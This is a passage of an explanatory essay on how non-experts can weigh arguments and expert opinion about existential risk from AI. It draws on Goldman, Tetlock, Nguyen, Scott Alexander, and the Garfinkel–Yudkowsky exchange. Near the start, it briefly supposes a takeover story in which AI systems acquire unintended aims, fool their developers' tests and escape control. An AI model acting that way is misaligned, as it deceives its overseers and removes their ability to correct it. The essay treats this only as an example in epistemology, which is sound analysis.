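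Now take a story about AI with five steps. Companies build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. They let the systems act with little supervision. Some of the systems acquire aims that nobody intended. Tests fail to reveal this, and then nobody manages to regain control. If each step has a probability of 80% given the ones before it, the probability of the whole story is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 0.33$$

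A listener who found every step likely may go home believing the story, although it is twice as likely to be false as true.

Reassuring stories have the same problem. In one such story, developers notice dangerous behaviour early, they admit it, researchers find a remedy, competitors adopt the remedy, and governments deal with anyone who doesn't. If each of these five steps is 80% likely, the whole story is also 33% likely.

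### The dispute over multiplying stages

Yudkowsky also thinks that people misuse this kind of multiplication, and he named the misuse the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's objections at length. One of Yudkowsky's examples was an analysis by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination might fail. With an even chance of surviving each stage, Trump would have had less than a 2% chance of winning the nomination, but he won it.

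Yudkowsky's first objection is that the probability of each stage has to assume that all the earlier ones have happened, and people who only imagine the earlier stages happening don't change their minds enough. If AI systems really had fooled their developers in every test, that would be startling evidence of their capabilities, and anyone who took it in would become more pessimistic about regaining control of them. His second objection is that there may be other ways to reach the same outcome, which would make some of the listed stages unnecessary.

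His third objection is that people avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can lower the final probability by listing more steps. Suppose the correct probability for each of the five steps above is 95%, which makes the whole story 77% likely. A listener who is uncomfortable going above 80% will give each step 80% and arrive at 33%. If the sceptic then splits every step in two, the correct probability for each half is about 97.5%, and the story is still 77% likely. But if the listener says 80% ten times, her answer falls to 11%.

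Yudkowsky's other example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics would work (freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them). Kaufman replied that he *had* made each probability conditional on the earlier stages, and that he knew of no other route likely enough to matter. He had also wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the estimate had been high enough, so he wasn't looking for reasons to say no. But he granted that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages vividly enough, and that his first attempt had so many categories of "other" failures that those alone added up to 75%.

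He also defended the method in general. Businesses use it to predict how many people will complete every step to becoming customers, and he thought it worked much better for them than guessing the total directly. This is a fair point, but a business can count how many people drop out at each step, and nobody has counts like that for advanced AI. *Multiple stages of fallacy (2023)*, a LessWrong post that uses AI takeover as its example, argues that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers even when the probabilities are conditional. Its author was 75% confident that the claims were largely correct.

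*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that the opposite trick is just as easy. Someone who wants an event to look likely can list many separate ways it could happen. Ten independent routes to disaster at 10% each give a total probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the right figure for each is 3%, the total should be 26%.

A listener can resolve much of this dispute by distinguishing the probability of a story from the probability of its outcome. Suppose she gives 33% to the alarming story above, which ends in catastrophe, and 33% to the reassuring one, which doesn't. The remaining third belongs to routes that neither storyteller mentioned, and some or all of those could also end in catastrophe, so its total probability is somewhere between 33% and 67%. A speaker who wants to frighten her can tell the first story and hope she doesn't multiply the probabilities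 of its steps, while one who wants to reassure her can do the multiplication and present the result as the probability of catastrophe, when it is only the minimum.

### Clarity

People don't have time to investigate every question fully, so they need some signal that they have thought about one enough. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, suggests that a feeling of clarity often serves as that signal. People keep investigating while they are confused and stop when the matter seems clear. But people can feel that something is clear without understanding it, so a speaker who can produce that feeling can make them stop before they find the flaws in the speaker's argument.

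Real understanding lets someone see how facts are connected, explain new cases quickly and pass the explanation on. A manipulator tries to produce the feeling of such understanding, and has an advantage over an honest rival, whose account must fit the facts even where they are untidy. Nguyen's most familiar example is the conspiracy theory. If a theory predicts that the corrupt media will attack it, each attack confirms the theory and gives the believer another satisfying sense of how things fit together.

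Nguyen's other main example is the numerical score. The United Nations' Human Development Index reduces the quality of life in a country to one number. People can rank, average and quote such numbers, and even if nobody intends it, they easily forget how many debatable judgments went into them.

The speakers in Toronto gave their audience similar shortcuts. Mitchell pointed to a series of past panics, and Tegmark to a series of ever deadlier weapons. Each pattern takes seconds to grasp and seems to explain AI, so a listener may never ask whether AI belongs in it. Tegmark's 10% and LeCun's comparison with an asteroid were appealing for the same reason, although neither man could have backed his estimate with a calculation as solid as the estimate sounded.

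Nguyen presents the main idea as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that people are more likely to accept a statement if it is easy to take in, for instance because it is familiar or in a legible font. This may be a sensible habit. Nguyen reports an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who concluded that ease is a good guide to truth wherever people meet more true statements than false ones. That condition probably holds for everyday subjects such as trains, recipes and neighbours. It is less likely to hold in a public dispute about the future, where nearly every familiar claim has an equally familiar denial.

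Nguyen recommends that listeners be suspicious of ideas that are a little too satisfying, much as people have learned to be wary of snacks that are a little too delicious. On its own, this suspicion would also count against good explanations, such as the explanation of why the 7 matters in the four-card puzzle, which is both very clear and correct. The philosopher J. D. Trout would rather ignore how satisfying an explanation feels and ask whether it makes good predictions. Nguyen replies that this suits scientists, who can wait, but not people who have to make up their minds quickly. Someone who has to judge a claim about 2040 today is in an especially bad position, because she can't wait to see whether the prediction comes true and has little besides the feeling to go on.

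### Who gets heard

Before an outsider hears any argument, somebody has chosen the speakers. The best-known study of how that choice affects accuracy is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over roughly two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who earned their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and he compared the forecasts with what happened. A typical question had three possible answers, such as that some quantity would stay about the same, rise or fall.

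On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave each answer a one-in-three chance, and worse than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue. About 15% of the events they considered impossible or nearly impossible happened, and roughly a quarter of the events they considered certain did not.

Tetlock also found that experts in demand with the media were less accurate and more overconfident than those who weren't. He argued that the worst forecasters tended to see everything through one big idea, which made their stories simple, their predictions bold, and the forecasters themselves appealing as guests. The better forecasters drew on many ideas and kept adding qualifications, which made them duller to listen to.

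Selection can produce this pattern even if lively people are initially no less careful than dull ones. Suppose there are 100 would-be experts: 25 careful and lively, 25 careful and dull, 25 careless and lively, and 25 careless and dull. If a person has to be careful or lively to make a career of giving advice, only the 25 who are both careless and dull drop out. Half of the 50 remaining lively experts are careful, compared with all 25 of the dull ones. Among established experts, then, the lively ones are less careful on average, and if broadcasters pick the liveliest, half of the people on air will be careless.

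Tetlock's result has limits. Well-known experts did worse only on average, so many of them may have been good forecasters. He promised participants anonymity, so nobody can look up how a particular pundit did. The questions were about politics and economics, mostly within a few years, rather than new technology. More importantly, fame doesn't help an outsider decide whom to believe when both sides of a debate are famous, as in Toronto, where it would have counted equally against all four debaters.

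The choice of debaters may matter especially for which positions an audience hears. A debate about existential risk needs people who will argue firmly for one side. Someone is a poor choice for either team if they think that the probability is 2%, that this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and that the answer depends on decisions nobody has made yet. An audience that hears only the two extremes can easily conclude that no other position is reasonable.

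### Claims are cheap

Irving and colleagues hoped to design a game in which refuting a lie is easier than telling one. In ordinary public argument, refuting a lie is often harder. Suppose a speaker spends two minutes making ten bad claims, each of which would take a minute to refute. His opponent also has two minutes, so she can refute only two of them, leaving eight unanswered. One refutation would be enough if the judge had to vote against anyone caught in a lie, but most audiences don't follow such a rule.

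The imbalance appears on both sides of the dispute over AI. It takes five seconds to say that people could just switch a dangerous system off, or that an intelligent enough system would find a way to stop them. Answering either claim properly requires explaining where such a system runs, who controls the computers and what it can do without being noticed.

The experiments with witnesses suggest a partial remedy. If confident errors damage a speaker's general credibility, the opponent needn't answer all ten claims. She can rebut the two that the speaker made most confidently and that she can most clearly show to be false, and the audience may then discount the other eight. A written exchange would remove the time limit, but that wouldn't help a reader who finds each new reply as convincing as the last.

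### When a convincing argument should count for little

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, described having this experience with ancient history in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), an essay he later republished with slight edits on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, whose *Ages in Chaos* offers a radically different chronology of the ancient world, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which were so devastating that he couldn't understand how he had ever believed Velikovsky. The rebuttals to the rebuttals made him feel silly for having doubted, and this went on for several more rounds.

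He stopped believing Velikovsky after reading several other cranks who were nearly as persuasive and contradicted one another. They traced Noah's Flood variously to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and giant waves from a meteor strike. At most one of these four theories could be true, so at least three of the cases he had found convincing were wrong. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field and decided to believe the professors of archaeology. He will now refuse to change his mind about the Early Bronze Age even if he agrees that a brilliant new argument makes perfect sense.

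In psychology, *learned helplessness* means giving up after repeated failures, and Alexander similarly gave up evaluating such arguments. He defended this as the correct use of Bayes' rule, because if false arguments convince him as often as true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and being convinced gives him no reason to change his beliefs.

People can still learn from good arguments because the ratio isn't 1 in every subject. Suppose a mathematics student finds 90% of valid proofs convincing and only 5% of invalid ones. Her ratio is 18, so she should usually believe the proofs that convince her. If she also finds 95% of true theories about ancient history convincing and 90% of false ones, her ratio there is about 1.06, and finding a theory convincing should barely change her confidence in it. Alexander similarly trusts his own reasoning in most cases, but makes an exception for notoriously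 deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

An outsider can learn something about her own ratio without learning who was right. She could take ten disputes, read a good case for each side, and note whether each case convinced her on first reading. The two sides contradict each other, so at least one is wrong in every dispute. If both sides convinced her in nine of the ten, then false cases convinced her at least nine times out of ten. Even if every true case also convinced her, her ratio is no better than 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, though ten disputes are a small sample. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because someone who is convinced by exactly one side each time may be reliably picking the true side, or may just be picking the side she already liked.

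A serious drawback of ignoring arguments is that people keep whatever wrong beliefs they already had. Alexander pointed out that to people who grew up in certain circles, "astrology doesn't work" is the claim that sounds weird. He was glad that some people don't follow his policy of ignoring arguments. They are more likely to become terrorists or Velikovskians, but he thought they were also the only ones who could discover that something everybody takes for granted is false and make others willing to consider it.

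Stubbornness can also protect people when clever arguments are bad. A law student who commented on Alexander's repost found the defenders of eugenics very convincing while researching its history. When the United States Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation in *Buck v. Bell*, its most admired justices were in the majority. The only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic whom the student considered wrong about almost everything else. Butler gave no reasons, so nobody knows whether he had spotted the flaws in the arguments or had refused to be moved by them.

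In the dispute over AI, Alexander's policy favours whichever view a listener already holds. Someone who assumes that life will go on much as before can use it to dismiss every argument for danger, including a sound one. Someone whose friends have all believed for years that disaster is coming can likewise dismiss every reassurance. Neither would get any closer to the truth, and they could disagree about AI forever even if both thought every argument they had heard was excellent.

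The policy worked well for Alexander in ancient history because the professors of archaeology broadly agreed with one another, so he could borrow their conclusion without following their reasoning. Anyone in the Toronto audience who tried to do the same would have found Bengio and LeCun on opposite sides of the debate.

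## The view that outsiders should judge the experts rather than the arguments

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked what a layperson can do when two people who claim expertise contradict each other. The novice he describes has no opinions about the subject, or doesn't trust the ones she has, and she has to decide before she could become an expert herself.

Goldman compared the novice to a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but she can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asked whether similar checks exist for people whose knowledge comes from training. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that laypeople can only trust experts blindly, because they don't have the experts' reasons. Goldman replied that a novice may still have her own reasons for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than the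 other's.

For Goldman, an expert in the full sense has many true beliefs about the main questions in a field and the skill to answer new ones. Someone who knows all the evidence but draws the wrong conclusions is an expert only in a weaker sense. Bengio and LeCun are both experts on AI in the weaker sense, but at most one of them can be largely right about the danger.

Goldman discussed five kinds of evidence an outsider might use to judge the experts: the arguments they give, how many other experts agree with each of them, other experts' appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

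### Judging a debater without following the debate

An expert's argument usually contains many claims that only specialists can check. Goldman called these *esoteric* and claims that anyone can check *exoteric*. An argument gives a novice *direct* justification for its conclusion if she has good grounds for believing the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. Esoteric premises usually rule this out, especially when another expert disputes them.

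The novice may still get indirect justification by watching how the two experts argue. Suppose Bob offers a rebuttal to every piece of Alice's evidence, but Alice never answers his. The novice can't tell whether Bob's rebuttals are sound, but Goldman thought she could take this *dialectical superiority* as an inconclusive sign that Bob has better information or methods. Quick, smooth answers may also suggest that Bob has met the objections before and thought them through. Goldman gave this much less weight, because a well-coached witness is quick and smooth too.

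The novice has to make two uncertain inferences, from an expert's performance to his expertise and from his expertise to the truth of what he says. Suppose the better-informed expert gives the fuller rebuttals 70% of the time and is right in 70% of disagreements. If the rebuttals give her no other evidence about who is right, the expert who gives the fuller ones is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If coaching means that the better-informed expert gives the fuller rebuttals only 55% of the time, that probability falls to 0.52, which is little better than guessing.

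Guerrero argues in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that coaching can mislead novices, who by assumption don't follow the content. A good coach can train a speaker to respond confidently to every objection, including those the speaker can't answer. People already coach court witnesses, salespeople and political candidates in this way.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. That is probably too strong, since knowing the subject must help a speaker answer objections at least a little. But the novice would have to know how much it helps compared with training in debate, and she can't learn that from the debate itself. The prime-number game that Irving and colleagues described avoids this difficulty by making the debaters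 continue until they reach a claim the novice can check for herself, but public debates seldom reach one.

### How many experts agree

Goldman objected to simply siding with the majority of experts, because a hundred people who agree may provide no more evidence than one. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Similarly, hearing a rumour from a fourth person adds no evidence if all four uncritically accepted it from the same source.

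He proved the point with Bayes' rule. Write *X* for the event that one expert believes a claim and *Y* for the event that another does. The likelihood ratio for learning that both believe it is

$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{true})}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{false})} = \frac{P(X \mid \text{true})}{P(X \mid \text{false})} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, \text{true})}{P(Y \mid X, \text{false})}$$

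The last fraction is what the second expert adds. If he follows the first expert blindly, he shares her belief with probability 1 whether the claim is true or false, so the fraction is 1 / 1 and he adds nothing. He also adds nothing if he goes along with her 80% of the time regardless of whether the claim is true, because 0.8 / 0.8 is also 1. He adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with her when she is right than when she is wrong.

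Suppose the first expert believes 80% of true claims of this kind and 40% of false ones. She is twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true, so her belief raises a novice's confidence in the claim from 50% to 67%. A hundred followers who agree with whatever she believes add no evidence, so the novice stays at 67%. If one colleague checks her reasoning and agrees, and would do so 90% of the time when the claim is true and 45% when it is false, the novice's confidence rises to 80%.

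Goldman described two ways a second opinion can gain this extra weight. The second expert may have reached it separately, for instance by running his own experiment. Or he may have listened to the first expert's reasons, looked for objections she had missed, and agreed only after answering them. A small group of such people can outweigh a large group of followers. If the guru in the example has a hundred followers, and two equally reliable independent experts reject the claim, the evidence is 2 in favour and 2 × 2 = 4 against. The novice should give the claim a probability of one in three, even though its supporters outnumber its opponents by about fifty to one.

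Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepted that siding with the majority of experts is often a bad idea but rejected the principle behind Goldman's argument. He thought Goldman's formal proof depended on an illegitimate assumption and found Goldman's examples unconvincing, and he gave a qualified defence of siding with the majority.

A follower's agreement can add evidence for a claim if the follower chose their leader well. Suppose half of all advisers are right 90% of the time and the other half are right 50% of the time. When an unknown adviser endorses a claim, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3. Suppose also that a student copies every opinion this adviser holds, but would have followed 80% of the good advisers and only 20% of the bad ones. The likelihood ratio for the adviser believing the claim *and* the student following him is 0.41 / 0.09, or about 4.6.

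This is consistent with Goldman's equation, because a follower who chooses like that is more likely to share the adviser's belief when it's true than when it's false. But it means a novice can't dismiss people merely because they repeat someone else's view. She has to ask how they came to trust that person. If a second student joined only because the first had, his agreement adds no evidence. Economists call a run of such copying an *information cascade*, and Coady used their work to explain what is right in Goldman's principle.

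An outsider will find it hard to tell which kind of agreement she is looking at. As Levy points out, scientists constantly have to rely on one another. Many papers have dozens of authors who couldn't repeat each other's work, and a biologist relies on evolutionary theory without checking it herself. The healthy amount of reliance differs from field to field, and only a specialist can say when there is too much.

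### Credentials, interests and results

Goldman treated credentials as another form of agreement among experts. A university awards a doctorate when established researchers are satisfied that the candidate has mastered their methods and accepts what they regard as the basic facts. A doctorate is therefore useful evidence of expertise only if those researchers are reliable, since someone trained in a mistaken field will have learned its mistakes.

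*Interests* are often easier to discover. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have been better at picking promising drugs. Still, a reader learns little from a favourable report if its sponsor almost never publishes unfavourable ones.

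Goldman thought a novice should prefer an expert with no reason to mislead over one who has a reason. He was more worried about a bias that everyone in a field shares. Researchers who compete for money may habitually exaggerate their results to outsiders, in which case consulting more of them won't help.

Guerrero thinks such conflicts are normal. People who ask an expert for advice are usually patients, clients, customers or voters, and the expert usually wants something from them. A doctor, for example, may want a patient to accept that a bad outcome was nobody's fault. Guerrero therefore separates the questions of whether a person is an expert, whether she is more of an expert than her rival, whether she is saying what she believes, and whether this particular statement is likely to be accurate. A novice who has answered the first two still doesn't know whether the expert is sincere, and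 a sincere expert can have a bias that she doesn't notice.

Goldman considered track records possibly the best evidence of all. He argued that novices can use them because a claim that only experts can assess at one time (esoteric) may be one that anyone can check later (exoteric). Ordinary people in the year 2000 couldn't say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to see the answer. If the same person keeps getting such predictions right, novices can conclude that she knows something they don't, without understanding how she knows it.

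Luck is a poor explanation for success when there are many possible answers. A doctor chooses from thousands of medicines, and engineers who land a spacecraft on the moon have found one of the few workable sequences of steps out of a vast number. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend. But Goldman admitted that a novice can only occasionally learn the track records of the two experts she is comparing. A juror, for instance, cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right.

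### Levy's objection

Levy agrees that all five kinds of evidence are relevant and that people already use them. But he argues that they cannot settle the disputes in which novices need them most, because both sides can usually display the same signs. Climate sceptics could point to Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and opponents of Covid vaccines to Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology. Critics of mainstream climate science accuse it of groupthink and say that its researchers have a financial interest too, since many depend on grants.

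Experts' track records can also be disputed. Researchers have estimated that the 2008 recession caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in wealthy countries, but there is also evidence that total mortality tends to fall in recessions. If experts can't agree on what happened, a novice can hardly judge their predictions about it. When a track record is clear enough for a novice to read, Levy expects that people will already have used it to settle the dispute.

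When experts judge a question outside their own field, philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing*. Levy thinks a novice does much the same when she decides that one group of scientists defers too much to its leaders or has been corrupted by its funding. Levy considers her judgment at least as unreliable as the trespassing expert's.

Levy thinks people extend trust they already have. A viewer of Fox News and a reader of the New York Times both respond sensibly to a caption that gives an expert's job title. They end up believing different experts because they trusted different institutions to begin with, and telling either to check credentials won't change that. Levy would rather repair the signals people use to decide whom to trust, as trade associations and governments did when buyers could no longer count on knowing the seller personally.

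His argument is convincing against anyone who expects the five tests to settle who is right. But a listener who thinks in probabilities only needs them to shift her estimate. If a difference in interests has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, a difference in track record has a ratio of 1.3, and the two are independent, together they take her from 50% to about 61%. That leaves the dispute unsettled, but it is about as much as she would learn from the side with a 20-point truth advantage winning a debate. A track record is also harder to fake than debating skill, because a speaker can get coaching in an afternoon but can't publish a correct forecast dated five years ago.

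### The five tests in the dispute over AI

An outsider who applies these tests in late 2026 can learn little from dialectical superiority. Goldman's example depends on one side being unable to answer the other, but after years of argument each side has a reply to almost everything the other says.

Counting experts gives outsiders useful but limited evidence. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatures are strong evidence that the concern isn't confined to a fringe. They are much weaker evidence for any particular probability, because people who think the chance is 1% and people who think it is 90% could both sign. Outsiders also can't tell from the list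 how many people refused to sign or why.

The signatories aren't fully independent either, since many of them work together and have read the same arguments. Some still deserve extra weight under Goldman's second route to independence. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, spent decades building the technology before warning about it publicly, so they had plenty of time to think of objections. By the same standard, LeCun's dissent counts for more because he once worked under Hinton and evidently hasn't adopted his view.

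Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, is harder to classify. He and LeCun both doubt that large language models can lead to human-level intelligence. They have often quarrelled about what is missing, so their agreement on this point is stronger evidence than agreement between two colleagues with the same research programme. But Marcus also signed the letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and has pressed for regulation. Anyone who cites him as dismissing the danger has confused doubts about how soon powerful AI will arrive with doubts about whether it needs controlling.

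Another problem with counting how many experts hold each view is that people choose what to work on. Most people who spend years studying catastrophic risk from AI found the early arguments worrying, while most who spend years building AI weren't worried enough to stop. A large majority of either group might therefore have agreed before any of them looked closely at the evidence.

Credentials are little help to outsiders. Bengio, Hinton and LeCun won their prize for making neural networks work, and no university awards a degree in forecasting what machines more capable than people will do. That question involves economics, politics and psychology as well as computing, so even a computer scientist who answers it is partly working outside their field. Coming from another field is therefore a weak reason to dismiss an economist or a philosopher who comments on AI.

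The *interests* of laboratory leaders are unusually hard to judge, because they sell the product they warn about. A warning might advertise the product, since calling a system dangerous implies that it is powerful, or it might help the company obtain rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. It might also lose the company customers and bring unwelcome regulation. An outsider who can't tell which effect is larger can't tell whether the warning serves the speaker's interest. She should give it some weight, but less than she would give the same warning from someone who clearly loses by making it. She should give the least weight to a laboratory's assurance that its own product is safe, because she would expect to hear that whether or not it was true.

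Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the risks, which looks like the kind of warning that requires more sacrifice from the speaker. But the industry employs many thousands of people, and newspapers report on the few who resign in alarm, not those who stay. An outsider who hears about a resignation only because it happened should learn less from it than if she had picked that person beforehand and waited to see what he did.

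Critics have interests too. LeCun argued against fears of extinction while he worked for Meta, which was developing AI, and later started a company to build an alternative to large language models, so he benefits if people believe those models are a dead end. Marcus has staked much of his reputation on the models' limits. Researchers who study catastrophic risk depend on donors who think the risk is serious. These interests don't show that anyone is insincere, but they do mean that Goldman's simplest case, in which only one of two experts has a motive to mislead, hardly ever arises in these disputes.

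Anyone who has used a chatbot has some evidence of its makers' track record, but it is easily misread. Levy notes that a novice who doesn't know how a language model works can still tell whether ChatGPT is working. He also observes that new brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can replace brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, a working chatbot is excellent evidence that its makers can build chatbots, but an outsider needs their earlier predictions to learn whether they can predict what its successors will do.

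### Whether Yudkowsky's early predictions should count against him

Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, applied this test to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who by then was writing that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent, and worried that newcomers were accepting Yudkowsky's figure largely out of respect for him. He argued that they should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of other intelligent people who had spent a lot of time on the question, even though Yudkowsky had probably thought about it longer than anyone else and had done as much as anyone to make people take it seriously.

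His clearest examples were also his oldest. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he apparently believed that his own small team would build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute he worked for was also developing a programming language for this purpose, Flare, described in its documentation as a huge advance.

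Garfinkel thought his other examples were more debatable. They included Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Robin Hanson and the probability of doom of around 50% that Yudkowsky recalled holding when Garfinkel thought the arguments for it still had large gaps. Garfinkel also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Readers replied that it was unfair to hold Yudkowsky, in his forties, to what he wrote at about twenty. He had long since disowned that work, and the forecast about his own team came with a warning that it was only a guess. Garfinkel was not persuaded. He thought that spending years of one's life on a prediction is very different from writing a foolish school essay. He also thought the nanotechnology forecast closely resembled the current one, since in both a new technology would soon kill everyone and very few people had noticed.

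The way Garfinkel chose the examples is a bigger problem than their age. He called them cherry-picked and said that a complete survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. If a hostile reader could find half a dozen bad predictions by anyone who has published for twenty-five years, finding them in Yudkowsky's work has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The examples do refute some admirers' claim that Yudkowsky has an exceptionally good record. But they can't show that his record is worse than anyone else's, because that would require examining his successes and other people's predictions in the same way.

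Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that most of those other people have no comparable record because they never made big claims. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident but thought that outsiders should defer to the *general direction* of his views more than to almost anyone else's. As evidence, he pointed out that the effective altruism community had moved strongly towards those views over the previous decade. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since a community can also move towards someone's views because he is persuasive.

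Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker does not necessarily give unusually reliable probabilities. Nobody in the discussion doubted that the risk deserved attention, and the important question now was whether it was 5% or 99%. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gave an example of why the number matters. If the chance of doom from AI is 99.99%, preventing a deadly pandemic can affect humanity's survival in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it can do so in half of all futures, which makes the same work 5,000 times as valuable.

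Ngo replied that people should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give weight to his view of the world as a whole, instead of copying his answers one at a time. He also pointed out a drawback of rewarding good calibration. Some people state their own conclusions from the arguments, while others first adjust their answer towards what their colleagues think. The second group will usually look more sensible, but an outsider who defers to them may be relying on opinions they partly took from others.

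Goldman's equation supports this last point. If a researcher says 10% because that is the average among her colleagues, she may be very well calibrated, but someone who has already heard the colleagues learns nothing from her. Yudkowsky is not averaging anyone's opinion, so his view adds some evidence even if he is less reliable than she is. How much it adds depends on how far to discount his confidence, which can't be estimated from six examples chosen for being bad. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not done enough to show how to weigh the failures against Yudkowsky's long study of the subject and his role in developing the arguments.

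## The view that outsiders should weigh the arguments themselves

Yudkowsky's failed predictions matter less to a reader who can check his arguments herself, and in 2007 he made a general case for checking arguments directly. He imagined a man, Arthur, hearing one surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist and another from a fourteen-year-old delinquent. Arthur reasonably gives the first claim a probability of 90% and the second 10%. He then asks both speakers for a full technical case, and the two cases are equally good. If Arthur can follow every step and the references check out, the geologist's claim now has at most a small advantage.

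It doesn't work the other way round. If Arthur has heard an excellent argument from one speaker and a feeble one from another, learning that they have the same credentials does little to make the two claims closer in plausibility.

Yudkowsky explained the difference with a garden sprinkler. Suppose the sprinkler is on for 10% of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time when it's on and never otherwise. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a slippery pavement a probability of 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. In the language of probability, the sprinkler *screens off* the night. Yudkowsky thought that argument screens off authority in the same way. True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts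 believe the claims because they have heard the arguments. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, and someone who already has the arguments doesn't need the sign:

$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument, authority}) = P(\text{claim} \mid \text{argument})$$

He conceded that this is never exactly true in practice. A good authority is more likely to know about any evidence on the other side, and some steps depend on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. He would trust the physicist E. T. Jaynes slightly more than himself if both made the same statement about probability. (He had also found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, and there the algebra settled the matter.)

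The equality fails badly for a listener who can't assess every step. Suppose she can follow an argument about AI except for one technical premise. The conclusion is 90% likely if the premise is true and 30% likely if it is false. Specialists are right about premises like this 90% of the time, and amateurs 50% of the time. If a specialist gives the argument, she should believe the conclusion with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. If an amateur gives the same argument word for word, she should believe it with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. If she could check the premise and found it true, her probability would be 0.90 whoever gave the argument. With five independent premises like this, and a conclusion that is 90% likely if all of them are true and 30% likely otherwise, her probability would be about 0.65 for the specialist and 0.32 for the amateur. So credentials, track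 records and the rest of Goldman's evidence about experts still matter for the steps she can't check.

Robin Hanson objected that speakers rarely give a full technical case to people who can follow it. They often present only a small part of what convinced them, so their belief still carries information about the rest.

Sometimes nobody has yet worked out all the objections to an argument. In the early 2000s, authors who expected a fast takeoff (one AI project improving itself so quickly that it outstrips everyone else) hadn't answered many of the possible objections. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* points out that other people published some of those objections only later, and that a number of readers then became more sympathetic to a slow takeoff. A careful reader in 2005 could have checked every step of the argument and still been overconfident, because nobody had yet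 written down some of the objections.

### Where experts are likely to be wrong

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) gives a different reason not to defer. He argued that an outsider can sometimes predict from experts' incentives where they will be wrong. If a share is obviously underpriced, anyone who notices can profit by buying it, which pushes the price up, so an amateur who thinks she has spotted a bargain is probably mistaken. But nobody can profit in that way by correcting a central bank, and the officials who set its policy don't lose their savings if they get it wrong.

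His main example was the Bank of Japan. After reading economists' blogs, he concluded that its policy was costing the country trillions of dollars. The bank later changed its leadership and policy, and he cited the 2.3% real growth that followed as confirmation. That is weak evidence, since many things affect a country's growth in a given year, and Japan's economy had grown by more than 4% in 2010 under the old policy. He also relied on economists for his view of monetary policy and used the bank's incentives to decide which of them to believe, which is a more modest achievement than outthinking them all.

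Experts can also go wrong when people ask them about something they have never had a chance to learn. AI researchers soon find out whether a design works, but they get almost no practice at predicting when machines will match human intelligence. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, looking for signs of skill. The experts disagreed widely, and as a group their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often put the date 15 to 25 years ahead.

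Most of the later predicted dates were still in the future in 2012, so the study couldn't show that experts were less accurate than they might have been. People who publish a date may also be unusual among their colleagues. But the study suggests that an expert's date is weak evidence. Someone who says "in twenty years" every year will eventually be right, but nobody could use her predictions to work out when.

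### One opinion among many

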